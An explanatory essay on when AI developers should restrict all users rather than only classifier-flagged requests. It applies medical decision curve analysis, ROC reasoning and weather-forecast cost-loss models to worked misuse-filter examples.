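# Blanket or Targeted Restrictions on AI Systems When Risk Classifiers Are Weak

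## Restricting everyone or only those who look risky

To prevent harmful use of an AI system, a company or government can impose a blanket (or uniform) restriction, which limits every user or every request in some area, or a targeted restriction, which limits only the cases that a risk classifier marks as risky. A risk classifier is any procedure, automated or human, that sorts requests or users by their estimated risk of harm. Most people prefer targeting because it leaves harmless users alone, but it depends on telling harmful cases from benign ones, which is often hard for AI systems. With a weak classifier, a targeted restriction can obstruct a large share of harmless users and still let many harmful ones through, and a blanket restriction may then do less damage overall. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where doctors face a similar choice between treating all patients, no patients,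 or only those who test positive.

Suppose a firm runs a chatbot that answers chemistry questions. Nearly all its users are students, teachers, hobbyists or people worried about household chemicals, but a few want to poison somebody. The firm has a filter that predicts from each question whether the asker means harm, and it is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The firm can let the chatbot answer everything, block all chemistry questions, or block only those the filter flags. If it relies on the filter, it will block many students' homework questions, and a poisoner who writes like a student will often get an answer.

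### Forms of restriction, and who imposes them

The simplest restriction is to block a question. Developers use at least three others, most of which can apply to all users or only to flagged ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described two layers of defence for a coding model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials, and ran automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity.

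A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a very capable model, to the public in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a biology request to it, the weaker Claude Opus 5 answered instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A user flagged by mistake is therefore better off than if the request had been refused, but a harmful user still gets whatever help the weaker model can give.

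A developer can also remove the capability, usually by deleting the relevant material from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. They found that filtering out individual tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) reduced the unwanted ability as much as deleting whole documents, with less harm to the abilities they wanted to keep. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for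 the previous model. The removal was therefore quite partial. It was also almost necessarily a blanket restriction, because a developer can do little to monitor users or sort their requests once they run the model on their own machines.

The fourth form is trusted access, in which vetted users get a less restricted version of a model than the public does. OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits, and reported the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved customers can use, completed 95.0%. Trusted access can also be combined with removal. One training technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in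 Protein Language Models* (2026) notes the advantage that the developer ends up with two models, one that keeps the capability for trusted users and one that lacks it.

Vetting is also a risk classifier, but it sorts people and organisations rather than requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access with fewer blocks. When deciding who may join, Anthropic considers what kind of work an organisation does, whether its identity can be confirmed, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and whom the work ultimately serves. These judgments are guesses about risk, so they can admit a risky applicant or reject a safe one.

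Developers impose most of these restrictions. Deployers, the firms that build products on another company's model, pass them on and can add their own. Sometimes the developer's terms leave deployers little choice. For example, OpenAI forbids firms with access to Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for security work, to extend that access to their own customers, even reputable ones.

Governments can also restrict AI systems, and a 2026 case shows how a targeted order can turn into a blanket restriction. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the last of the controls on June 30. Later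 in June, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol by default and gave access only to customers the administration had approved, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

A blanket restriction applies uniformly within a limited area, which can be a topic, a model, a product or a country. The June suspension covered two of Anthropic's models and left the others running. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a blanket restriction within biology that let it open the model for everything else. Such restrictions still require a way to tell what falls inside the area. Anthropic needed a classifier to recognise biology, and according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" was enough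 to trigger a downgrade in the first days. Recognising a topic is nonetheless much easier than recognising a motive, so a blanket restriction on a topic can be feasible where targeting the harmful requests within it isn't.

### What a risk classifier gets right and wrong

Motive is hard to recognise because many capabilities are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone patching a program or someone planning to break into it. Anthropic gives an example from pharmacology, where scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Legitimate and malicious users may word such requests identically, and when they do, improving the filter won't tell them apart, though a check on the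 person might.

It helps to count. Say the chemistry chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 come from people who mean harm.

| | Filter flags the question | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Benign | 3,960 | 5,940 | 9,900 |
| Total | 4,020 | 5,980 | 10,000 |

The harm rate, π, is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 3,960 of 9,900, or 40%. (Medical writers call π the prevalence, H the sensitivity and 1−F the specificity.) Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 60 of 4,020, or about 1.5%, so the filter blocks 66 harmless questions for each harmful one.

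The filter classifies 6,000 of the 10,000 questions correctly, which is the 60% from the start of the example. But this figure is a poor guide, because a filter that never flagged a question would be right 99% of the time. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the traffic as much as on the filter. With the same H and F but a harm rate of 10%, precision would be about 14%.

A real firm can never fill in the whole table. It can count what its filter flagged and what it let through, but it mostly can't observe who meant harm, and people may disagree about what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and they concede that the notion is contentious and political.

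### Cutoffs, the ROC curve and calibration

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as a flag. Suppose the chemistry filter's scores follow a bell curve for benign questions and another of the same width for harmful ones, and the harmful curve sits half a standard deviation higher. The two overlap almost entirely. The table of 10,000 questions corresponds to a cutoff in the middle, and the firm could pick a different one without changing the filter:

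| Cutoff | H | F | Harmful questions caught, of 100 | Benign questions flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22% | 10% | 22 | 990 | 2.2% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |
| Low | 90% | 78% | 90 | 7,722 | 1.2% |

Lowering the cutoff catches more harm but also blocks more harmless people. Developers sometimes lower it to create what they call a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that they block to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any of its earlier launches.

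Plotting H against F for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing (H and F both 0), which amounts to restricting nobody, to the corner where it flags everything (both 1), which amounts to restricting everybody. Widening the safety margin far enough therefore leads to a blanket restriction. A useless classifier gives a straight diagonal between the corners, since it flags the same share of harmful and benign cases at each cutoff. The better the classifier, the further its curve bows away from that diagonal.

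The area under the ROC curve (AUC) sums this up as the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chemistry filter has an AUC of about 0.64. AUC measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate harmful from benign cases across all cutoffs. It doesn't depend on the harm rate, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers but isn't enough to decide whether to use one.

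Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a classifier's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this with a model that predicts cancer. Dividing all its predictions by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same. But a man whose risk is 40% would then be told it is 4%, and he may well skip a biopsy he needs. A classifier can also overstate risk. A calibrated version of the chemistry filter would give a probability above 5% for only about two of the 10,000 questions, since harm is rare and the scores carry little information. If a filter like this one gives a risk of 70%, that number is wrong, even if the filter ranks the questions sensibly.

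### Three policies and one total

The firm has three policies to compare: restrict nobody, restrict everybody in the area, or restrict the flagged. To compare them it needs two values. The benign cost, B, is the value lost when it restricts one benign case. The harm loss, L, is the harm averted when it restricts one harmful case, and L is small if the asker can easily get the same help elsewhere. The average loss per request is then

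- πL for restricting nobody, because all the harm goes ahead;
- (1−π)B for restricting everybody, because every benign user pays;
- π(1−H)L + (1−π)FB for restricting the flagged, which adds the harm that the classifier misses to the benign value that it blocks.

The best policy is the one with the smallest loss, and two quantities make policies easier to compare. The threshold probability is the probability of harm above which the expected benefit of restricting a case outweighs the expected loss. Restricting a case that has probability p of being harmful averts pL and loses (1−p)B, so the threshold is p = B/(B+L). Vickers and his colleagues imagine a doctor who would accept up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. The cost ratio, r, applies the same trade-off to the whole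 population. It is the benign value lost by restricting everyone divided by the harm averted, (1−π)B / (πL).

Let B be 1 and L be 500 in the chemistry example, so that r is about 0.2. Over the 10,000 questions, the total loss is 50,000 if the firm restricts nobody, 9,900 if it switches off chemistry, and 23,960 if it uses the filter at the middle cutoff. Of that last figure, 20,000 is harm from the 40 questions the filter misses. The high and low cutoffs also give larger losses than the blanket restriction. These values are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If L were 100, using the filter would give the smallest loss, and if L were 20, the firm should restrict nobody.

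Anderljung and Hazell propose a different measure, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies three terms: the ratio of total misuse harm to total use value (1/r), the ratio of true to false positives (H/F), and a term for how strongly the intervention affects each group, which is 1 when a block stops both completely. A higher product means a stronger case for intervening. With L at 500, the product is about 7.6 for the chemistry filter and about 5 for the blanket restriction, where H and F are both 1. The filter scores higher but leaves the firm with more than twice the total loss, because the product measures harm averted per unit of benign value lost and leaves out the harm that still gets through. The filter averts 30,000 of harm and loses 3,960 of value. Moving from the filter to the blanket restriction averts another 20,000 and loses another 5,940, which is a worse ratio, but the harm averted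 is still far greater than the value lost.

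## Comparing the three policies

In the chemistry example, the best policy changed whenever L did. The values of L at which the policies change rank can be calculated directly from the filter's hit rate and false-positive rate.

### The range in which a classifier is best

Dividing the three average losses by πL, the harm that occurs if the firm restricts nobody, keeps them in the same order and leaves only r, H and F:

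- 1 for restricting nobody;
- r for restricting everybody;
- (1−H) + rF for restricting the flagged.

A blanket restriction therefore beats doing nothing when r is below 1, meaning that the harm it averts is worth more than the benign use it stops. The classifier beats doing nothing when (1−H) + rF < 1, which rearranges to r < H/F. It beats the blanket restriction when (1−H) + rF < r. Moving the rF across gives 1−H < r(1−F), or r > (1−H)/(1−F). Putting these together, the classifier is the best of the three policies only when

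(1−H)/(1−F) < r < H/F.

The blanket restriction is best below this window, and the firm should restrict nobody above it. The chemistry filter has an H of 0.6 and an F of 0.4, so its window runs from 0.67 to 1.5. The example's three values of L, 500, 100 and 20, give an r of about 0.2, 1 and 5, which fall below, inside and above the window.

Any classifier that does better than chance has H greater than F, so the lower end of the window is below 1 and the upper end is above 1. The window therefore always includes r = 1, where the firm would otherwise be indifferent between a blanket restriction and none. A classifier that flags at random has H equal to F, so both ends are 1 and the window closes. The loss from a targeted restriction is then a weighted average of the losses from the other two policies, so it can't be lower than both.

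If the firm already restricts the flagged cases, restricting the rest would avert a further π(1−H)L of harm and lose a further (1−π)(1−F)B of benign value, which is worthwhile exactly when r < (1−H)/(1−F). So a blanket restriction is best when even the cases the classifier clears are too risky to allow. By the same reasoning, restricting nobody is best when even the cases it flags are too safe to be worth restricting.

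Of the 5,980 questions the chemistry filter cleared, 40 (0.67%) were harmful, compared with 1.5% of those it flagged. The threshold probability for blocking a question, B/(B+L), is about 0.2% when L is 500. Cleared questions are about three times as risky as that, so the firm should block them too. When L is 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so the firm should allow even flagged questions. The filter is useful only if the threshold falls between 0.67% and 1.5%, because otherwise the firm would treat cleared and flagged questions alike.

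The window depends only on the classifier, while r depends only on the traffic and on the values the firm assigns to harm and benefit. A team can therefore work out the window from test results before anyone agrees on r.

### One harmful case in a thousand

Harm is probably rarer in most AI traffic than the 1% in the chemistry example, so let π be 1 in 1,000. With B = 1, r is 999/L. A weak filter with H = 0.6 and F = 0.4 is then best only if L is between about 666 and 1,499. A much stronger classifier, with H = 0.95 and F = 0.005, is best if L is between about 5 and 19,900. The table gives the total loss per 1,000 cases.

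| L | r | Restrict nobody | Restrict everybody | Weak filter | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 | 999 | 400 | 5 |
| 500 | 2 | 500 | 999 | 600 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 800 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 999 | 2,400 | 255 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 999 | 20,400 | 2,505 |

The weak filter beats both defaults only at L = 1,000, where it reduces the loss by just a fifth. To justify using it, the firm would have to know that stopping one harmful case is worth more than 666 benign answers but less than 1,499. The upper end of that window is only 2.25 times the lower end, and it is hard to imagine anyone estimating the harm from misuse that precisely. The upper end of the strong classifier's window is about 3,800 times the lower end, so a rough estimate of L would usually be enough.

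Even the strong classifier does worse than the blanket restriction in the last row. It misses one harmful case in twenty, and at L = 50,000 the missed cases cause 2,500 in harm per 1,000 requests, more than the total benign value of the traffic. Whether that value of L is extreme depends on what a benign answer is worth. If it is worth ten cents, the strong classifier's window ends at a harm of about $2,000 per harmful case. However, L is an average over all harmful cases, and most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous presumably never do anything with the answer. A firm that sets L to the damage done by a successful attack will overstate it, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and restrict too much.

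The same window can be expressed in terms of the harm rate, π. With L at 1,000, the weak filter is best when π is between about 0.07% and 0.15%, and the strong classifier is best when π is between about 0.0005% and 2%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar rule for doctors, with two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between.

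Their thresholds also account for the risks of the test itself, which the three losses above leave out. Running an AI classifier costs money and adds delay, and vetting a person costs much more. Any such cost narrows the window from both ends. In the example with L at 1,000, the weak filter reduces the loss by only about 0.2 per request compared with the better default, so the firm shouldn't use it if running it costs more than a fifth of the value of a benign answer. The strong classifier would still be worth running at a cost of 0.9.

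### Decision curves in medicine

The window isn't a new result. Medical statisticians reach the same answer with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It compares a test or prediction model with two default strategies, treating every patient and treating none. The measure is net benefit, defined as

net benefit = πH − (1−π)F × p/(1−p),

where p is the threshold probability. The first term is the share of all patients whom the test correctly flags. The second is the share whom it flags by mistake, multiplied by an exchange rate that converts false alarms into the same unit as correct ones. Since p = B/(B+L), the exchange rate p/(1−p) is simply B/L.

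Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has a net benefit of π − (1−π)B/L. Each policy's loss, as used above, is πL minus L times its net benefit, so the policy with the highest net benefit always has the smallest loss. The classifier has a higher net benefit than treating nobody when r < H/F, and a higher net benefit than treating everybody when r > (1−H)/(1−F).

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) works through a case in which the blanket policy is better. In it, 100 men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, and 25 of them have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men and catches 22 of the cancers. Using it would spare 28 men a biopsy, 25 of whom don't need one, and miss three cancers. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer, each unnecessary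 biopsy counts 1/9 as much as a cancer found. Biopsying everybody then has a net benefit of 16.7%, compared with 16.4% for following the marker, so the doctor should biopsy all 100 men.

In the terms used for AI systems, the marker has H = 0.88 and F = 0.67, and its window starts at 0.36. The doctor's r is 0.33, just below the window. Of the 28 men the marker clears, three (10.7%) have cancer, so this doctor, who biopsies anyone whose risk is above 10%, would biopsy them too. A doctor with a threshold of 20% should use the marker.

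Neither doctor has made a mistake, because they value a missed cancer differently. The method therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. For prostate biopsies, the three statisticians use 5% to 20%. They quote a urologist who notes that about 4% of biopsies lead to an infection, so the risk of cancer should be higher than that to justify a biopsy, and who can't imagine many patients refusing one if their risk was above 20%. If the model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, nobody has to settle on a single threshold.

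A developer could similarly ask its staff how many harmless requests they would block to stop one harmful one. Suppose the answers ran from 200 to 5,000. In the example with π at 1 in 1,000, the strong classifier would be best for all of them. If only the weak filter were available, it would be best only for staff whose answers fell in a narrow band, and everyone above the band would want a blanket restriction.

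The burden of the restriction also matters. Vickers and colleagues describe a prediction model with an AUC of 0.79 in a group of men, 10% of whom have aggressive cancer. Using the model is better than biopsying everybody unless the risk threshold for biopsy is below 2% or 3%. They consider a threshold that low hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is far less invasive. Even a model this good might do worse than a blanket policy if the intervention were mild enough.

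All of this assumes that the firm knows H and F. Testing a classifier on the data used to fit it makes it look better than it is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a model that predicts an outcome from 20 columns of random numbers in 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the outcome. On those patients, the model will typically have an AUC of about 0.70, but on new patients it would do no better than chance. A firm that tested its filter this way could calculate a respectable window for a filter with no predictive ability.

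### What a forecast is worth

Weather forecasters arrived at the same comparison independently through the cost-loss model, which dates back to the 1920s. A council can pay to grit the roads, or leave them and suffer a loss if ice forms. It can grit every night, never grit, or follow the forecast. Allan Murphy, a pioneer in assessing probability forecasts, wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". Palmer and Richardson (2014) use this remark in *Decisions, decisions…!* to argue that a forecast should be judged by the decisions it improves.

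The council's problem differs slightly from the model above because the council pays C whenever it grits, on icy nights as well as mild ones, whereas a firm loses B only when it restricts a benign user. The two models match if B equals C and the harm loss equals the damage from ice minus C. The threshold probability is then the gritting cost divided by the damage from ice.

Forecasters usually express the result as a share of what perfect knowledge would be worth. The saving is measured against the better of the two defaults, so a forecast has a value of 0 if it does no better than always or never acting, and 1 if it is never wrong. With the losses divided by πL, as before, perfect knowledge has a loss of 0, so

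value = [min(1, r) − (1−H) − rF] / min(1, r).

This is greatest at r = 1, where it equals H − F. Richardson explains in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* that the two defaults have the same expected loss there, so knowing how often the event happens doesn't help the decision maker, and the forecast has the most to add. As r moves away from 1, one default becomes harder to beat.

The weak filter's value can therefore never exceed 0.2, a fifth of a perfect classifier's, whatever π, B and L are. The strong classifier's value is at most 0.945. Value can also fall well below zero. In the chemistry example with L at 500, the filter's value is about −1.4, because its loss exceeds that of the blanket restriction by 1.4 times what perfect knowledge would save. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, point out that value has no lower limit,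 and that a negative value means the user would do better to ignore the forecast and follow the best default.

Real forecasts behave as the formula predicts. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* assesses a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Users whose precautions cost about 0.3 of their potential loss could get up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it. Richardson also collected estimates from the few studies that had measured the ratio, and they were mostly low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for winter road gritting. When rain is as common as it was in this assessment, someone with a ratio that low should take precautions every day. The ratio would also be low for catastrophic misuse of AI, since the benign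 value of an answer is tiny next to the harm.

Averages over many users can hide this. Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier skill score, a standard measure of forecast skill, equals a forecast's average value to users spread evenly over all possible cost-loss ratios. For heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time, ECMWF's probability forecast was worth about 0.6 to the best-placed user and only 0.06 on average. A weather centre has to serve all of these users, but a firm setting a single policy needs to know only its own cost-loss ratio, r, so a general score for its classifier isn't much help.

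The model depends on some strong assumptions. Richardson notes that it requires a number for every consequence and treats the user as caring only about the long-run average expense. Zhu and colleagues give loss of life as an example of a consequence that is hard to express in dollars. A firm that fears one enormous loss more than many small ones adding up to the same total would want more restriction than the window implies. Some harm may happen despite a restriction, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Zhu and colleagues include a loss that precautions can't prevent and find that it cancels out because it is the same under every policy. L is therefore defined as the harm averted, and a partial restriction that averts less of the harm has a smaller L.

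### What the Misuse-Use Tradeoff leaves out

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff of Anderljung and Hazell multiplies 1/r, which they call the Value Ratio, by a Targetedness Ratio, which is H/F when a restriction completely stops the cases it catches. (Their sentence defining the Targetedness Ratio has it upside down, but the formula they print, and the argument around it, have it this way round.)

They don't say how high the product must be for a restriction to be worthwhile. The natural threshold is 1, and (1/r) × (H/F) > 1 is the same condition as r < H/F, which sets the upper end of the window. A targeted restriction that meets this condition is better than no restriction, but it may still be worse than a blanket one, because the product doesn't account for the lower end.

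The chemistry filter could outscore the blanket restriction this way despite its larger loss, and so could other classifiers. A blanket restriction flags everyone, so its Targetedness Ratio is always 1, and any classifier that beats chance has a ratio above 1. Someone who ranked policies by this product would never choose a blanket restriction if a better-than-chance classifier were available, however weak it was and however large the harm. Anderljung and Hazell recommend only that such estimates inform decisions, so they aren't committed to ranking policies this way, but a reader could easily make that mistake.

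The firm can fix this by using their formula twice, first to check that the classifier beats doing nothing, and then on the cases the classifier clears, to decide whether to extend the restriction to everybody. Extending it catches a further 1−H of the misuses and 1−F of the uses, so the product for this step is (1/r) × (1−H)/(1−F). With L at 50,000, this is about 2.5 for the strong classifier, and the firm should restrict everybody. With L at 5,000, it is about 0.25, and the firm should use only the classifier. Medical researchers routinely make both comparisons. For example, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as adding clinical value only if its net benefit exceeds both that of treating everybody and that of treating nobody.

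Elsewhere Anderljung and Hazell consider something close to a blanket restriction. They argue that restricting a capability becomes far more appealing when the harms of misuse outweigh the benefits of use, and that it may then be a blessing if the restriction destroys the system's value entirely. Their example is DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people. In the model this is the condition r < 1, under which a blanket restriction beats doing nothing but isn't necessarily the best policy. When L is 5,000, misuse does five times as much harm as benign use does good, yet the strong classifier's loss is 255, compared with 999 for the blanket restriction. DeepNude is a convincing case for a blanket restriction because it had almost no benign use worth protecting, so r was close to zero and hardly any classifier would have been good enough to do better.

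They also suggest that very large harms justify paying more to design a well-targeted restriction, and the table roughly shows how much more. At L = 5,000, a firm with only the weak filter should use a blanket restriction, and replacing that with the strong classifier would save 744 per 1,000 cases. Building the classifier would be worthwhile if it cost less than these savings over its lifetime.

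Both tests apply to a real classifier. In 2023 OpenAI published a tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Anderljung and Hazell thought the tool might not be targeted enough to help against phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into revealing secrets. Its window runs from about 0.81 to 2.9, and its value is at most 17% of a perfect detector's. An email provider deciding whether to block messages with it would presumably have an r far above 2.9, since most emails are written by people and losing them is harmful, so the provider should block nothing. If r were below 0.81, as it might be on a channel full of automated fraud, closing the channel would be better than using the detector.

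## What weak discrimination does to the choice

When a risk classifier is weak, the benefit of using it instead of a blanket restriction can be too small to cover the cost of running it, and a firm that uses it slightly wrongly can lose far more than it stood to gain. A firm that blocks every chemistry question does ignore useful information, since even a poor filter gives some information about each question. Decision theorists have proved that looking at free information before choosing cannot make the expected result worse, but the proof assumes that the information is free and that the firm uses it correctly.

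### Why free information can't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out in full and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Someone has to choose an action without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. They can choose now, or they can make a costless observation first. Let v(j,k) be the value of action j when the observation gives result k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

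- choosing now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ v(j,k), because one action has to serve for every result;
- looking first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ v(j,k), because the person can pick the best action for each result.

Choosing after seeing the classifier's result has at least as high an expected value as choosing without it, because the best action for a given result does at least as well on that result as any other action. The expected value is higher only if some result would change the choice.

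With L at 500, the firm should block every question, because even those the chemistry filter clears are too risky to answer. It then loses 9,900, the same as without the filter. With L at 100, the firm should answer the cleared questions, which reduces its loss from 9,900 to 7,960.

The firm can also move the cutoff. A blanket restriction is the lowest possible cutoff, so the best cutoff does at least as well. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) show in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that the best cutoff is at the point on the ROC curve where the slope is (1−π)/π × p/(1−p), where p is the threshold probability. This expression equals r. The slope at any score is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that score is among harmful questions as among benign ones. The firm should therefore block a question if its score has a likelihood ratio above r.

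In the chemistry example the two bell curves have the same width, so the likelihood ratio keeps falling towards zero as the score drops. However large L is, some questions score low enough that the firm should answer them, so strictly speaking a blanket restriction is never the best use of this filter.

### The best cutoff for a weak filter

With L at 500, r is about 0.2, and the best cutoff is about three standard deviations below the average benign score. The firm would block nearly all the harmful questions and about 99.85% of the 9,900 benign ones, answering about 14 benign questions. The small chance of answering a harmful question adds an expected loss of about 12. The net gain is less than 2, or about 0.02% of the 9,900 loss under the blanket restriction.

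If a harmless answer is worth ten cents, the filter saves 17 cents per 10,000 questions, so almost any running cost would exceed the savings. The firm would also struggle to find the right cutoff, because only about one harmful question in 4,000 scores below it. To check the cutoff directly, the firm would need many thousands of known harmful questions.

Better classifiers have a much larger effect. The table keeps r at 0.2 and moves the two bell curves further apart, using the best cutoff each time.

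| AUC | Benign cases restricted | Harmful cases restricted | Loss saved compared with a blanket restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 99.9% | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| 0.76 | 87% | 98% | 5% |
| 0.86 | 63% | 97% | 20% |
| 0.92 | 42% | 96% | 40% |
| 0.98 | 17% | 98% | 73% |

Improving a weak filter adds very little value at first and a lot later. Even with an AUC of 0.92, which most people would consider good, the firm should block 42% of harmless questions.

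How good a classifier has to be depends on r. At an r of 0.02, the filter with an AUC of 0.76 reduces the better default's loss by only 0.007%. The chemistry filter reduces it by at least 1% only when r is between about 0.4 and 2.5. With the cutoff fixed at its middle setting, the chemistry filter was the best policy when r was between 0.67 and 1.5, so being able to move the cutoff helps only a little.

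All this assumes that scores follow bell curves, and other classifiers with a low AUC can be more useful. Suppose a check identifies a fifth of benign users with certainty, perhaps because they log in through a school, and gives no information about anyone else. Its AUC is only 0.60, but the firm can safely answer that fifth, which cuts the loss from a blanket restriction by 20%. A check that instead identifies a fifth of harmful users with certainty, and gives no information about the rest, also has an AUC of 0.60. At an r of 0.2 it is worthless, because the users it doesn't flag are still too risky to answer. When r is well below 1, a firm should care mostly about how confidently its classifier can identify benign users, which AUC measures poorly.

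### How a firm can end up worse off

Torsell quotes Good's condition that the cost of the observation is negligible. Skyrms makes several others explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that observing doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Harmful users break this condition too when they reword their requests after learning what the filter catches. The proof also assumes that the decision maker will update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, and firms can easily fail to do either.

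The simplest way to make a classifier worse than a blanket rule is to fix its cutoff. One common method picks the cutoff with the largest H − F, where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, but that cutoff is best only if r is 1. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this method on data from 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. Their model predicted these deaths from age, sex, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure. If doctors set the cutoff to match their own threshold probability, the model beat treating everybody and treating nobody for thresholds from about 15% to 50%, or an r of about 0.4 to 2.3. With the cutoff fixed at 31%, where H − F was largest, the model's net benefit quickly fell below the two defaults as the threshold moved away from 31%.

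Poor calibration can do more damage than weak discrimination. Suppose the chemistry filter ranks questions exactly as before but gives every probability ten times too low. With L at 500, the firm blocks any question whose stated risk is above 0.2%, which now means a true risk above 2%. It catches only about 12 of the 100 harmful questions, and its loss is about 44,300, more than four times that of the blanket restriction. If the filter gave every probability ten times too high, the firm would block everything, and its loss would be less than 2 above the loss at the ideal cutoff. Even at the ideal cutoff, then, the filter barely improves on blocking everything, and it becomes slightly worse if it understates each risk by a fifth or the firm sets L a fifth too low.

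This doesn't contradict Good, because his theorem concerns the loss the firm expects given its own probabilities. Hosiasson had a separate argument about actual winnings. As Torsell reconstructs it, a better-informed gambler will win at least as much, provided the gambler is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities guiding the bets equal the real frequencies.

A classifier can be good in one population and poor in another. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that organisations often buy models that vendors developed for different people or tasks, so they can't rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. One example is a widely used model from the company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised an alert for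 18% of all inpatients. The model's window therefore runs from roughly 0.8 to 2. A hospital with an r below this window would do better to treat every inpatient as a possible case than to rely on the alerts. Liu and colleagues add that so many alerts can exhaust staff, which the calculation above leaves out.

### Rare outcomes

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they were using tests to decide on diagnosis and treatment. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than someone could make from base rates alone. They complained that researchers virtually never reported base rates, which made most tests difficult or impossible to evaluate.

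This standard is hard to meet when the outcome is rare. A classifier makes more correct decisions than allowing everything only if πH > (1−π)F, or H/F > (1−π)/π. At one harmful case in 1,000, H/F must exceed 999. The strong classifier from the earlier comparison, with H = 0.95 and F = 0.005, has a ratio of 190. It makes about five mistakes per 1,000 cases, compared with one if everything is allowed.

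However, counting mistakes treats a missed poisoner and a blocked student as equally bad, which amounts to setting B equal to L. When L is larger, the strong classifier can be well worth using despite its low score on this test.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to equate the probability of a sign given a diagnosis (H) with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign (precision). The strong classifier has an H of 95% and a precision of 16%, so someone who confuses the two will think that nearly everyone it flags is dangerous.

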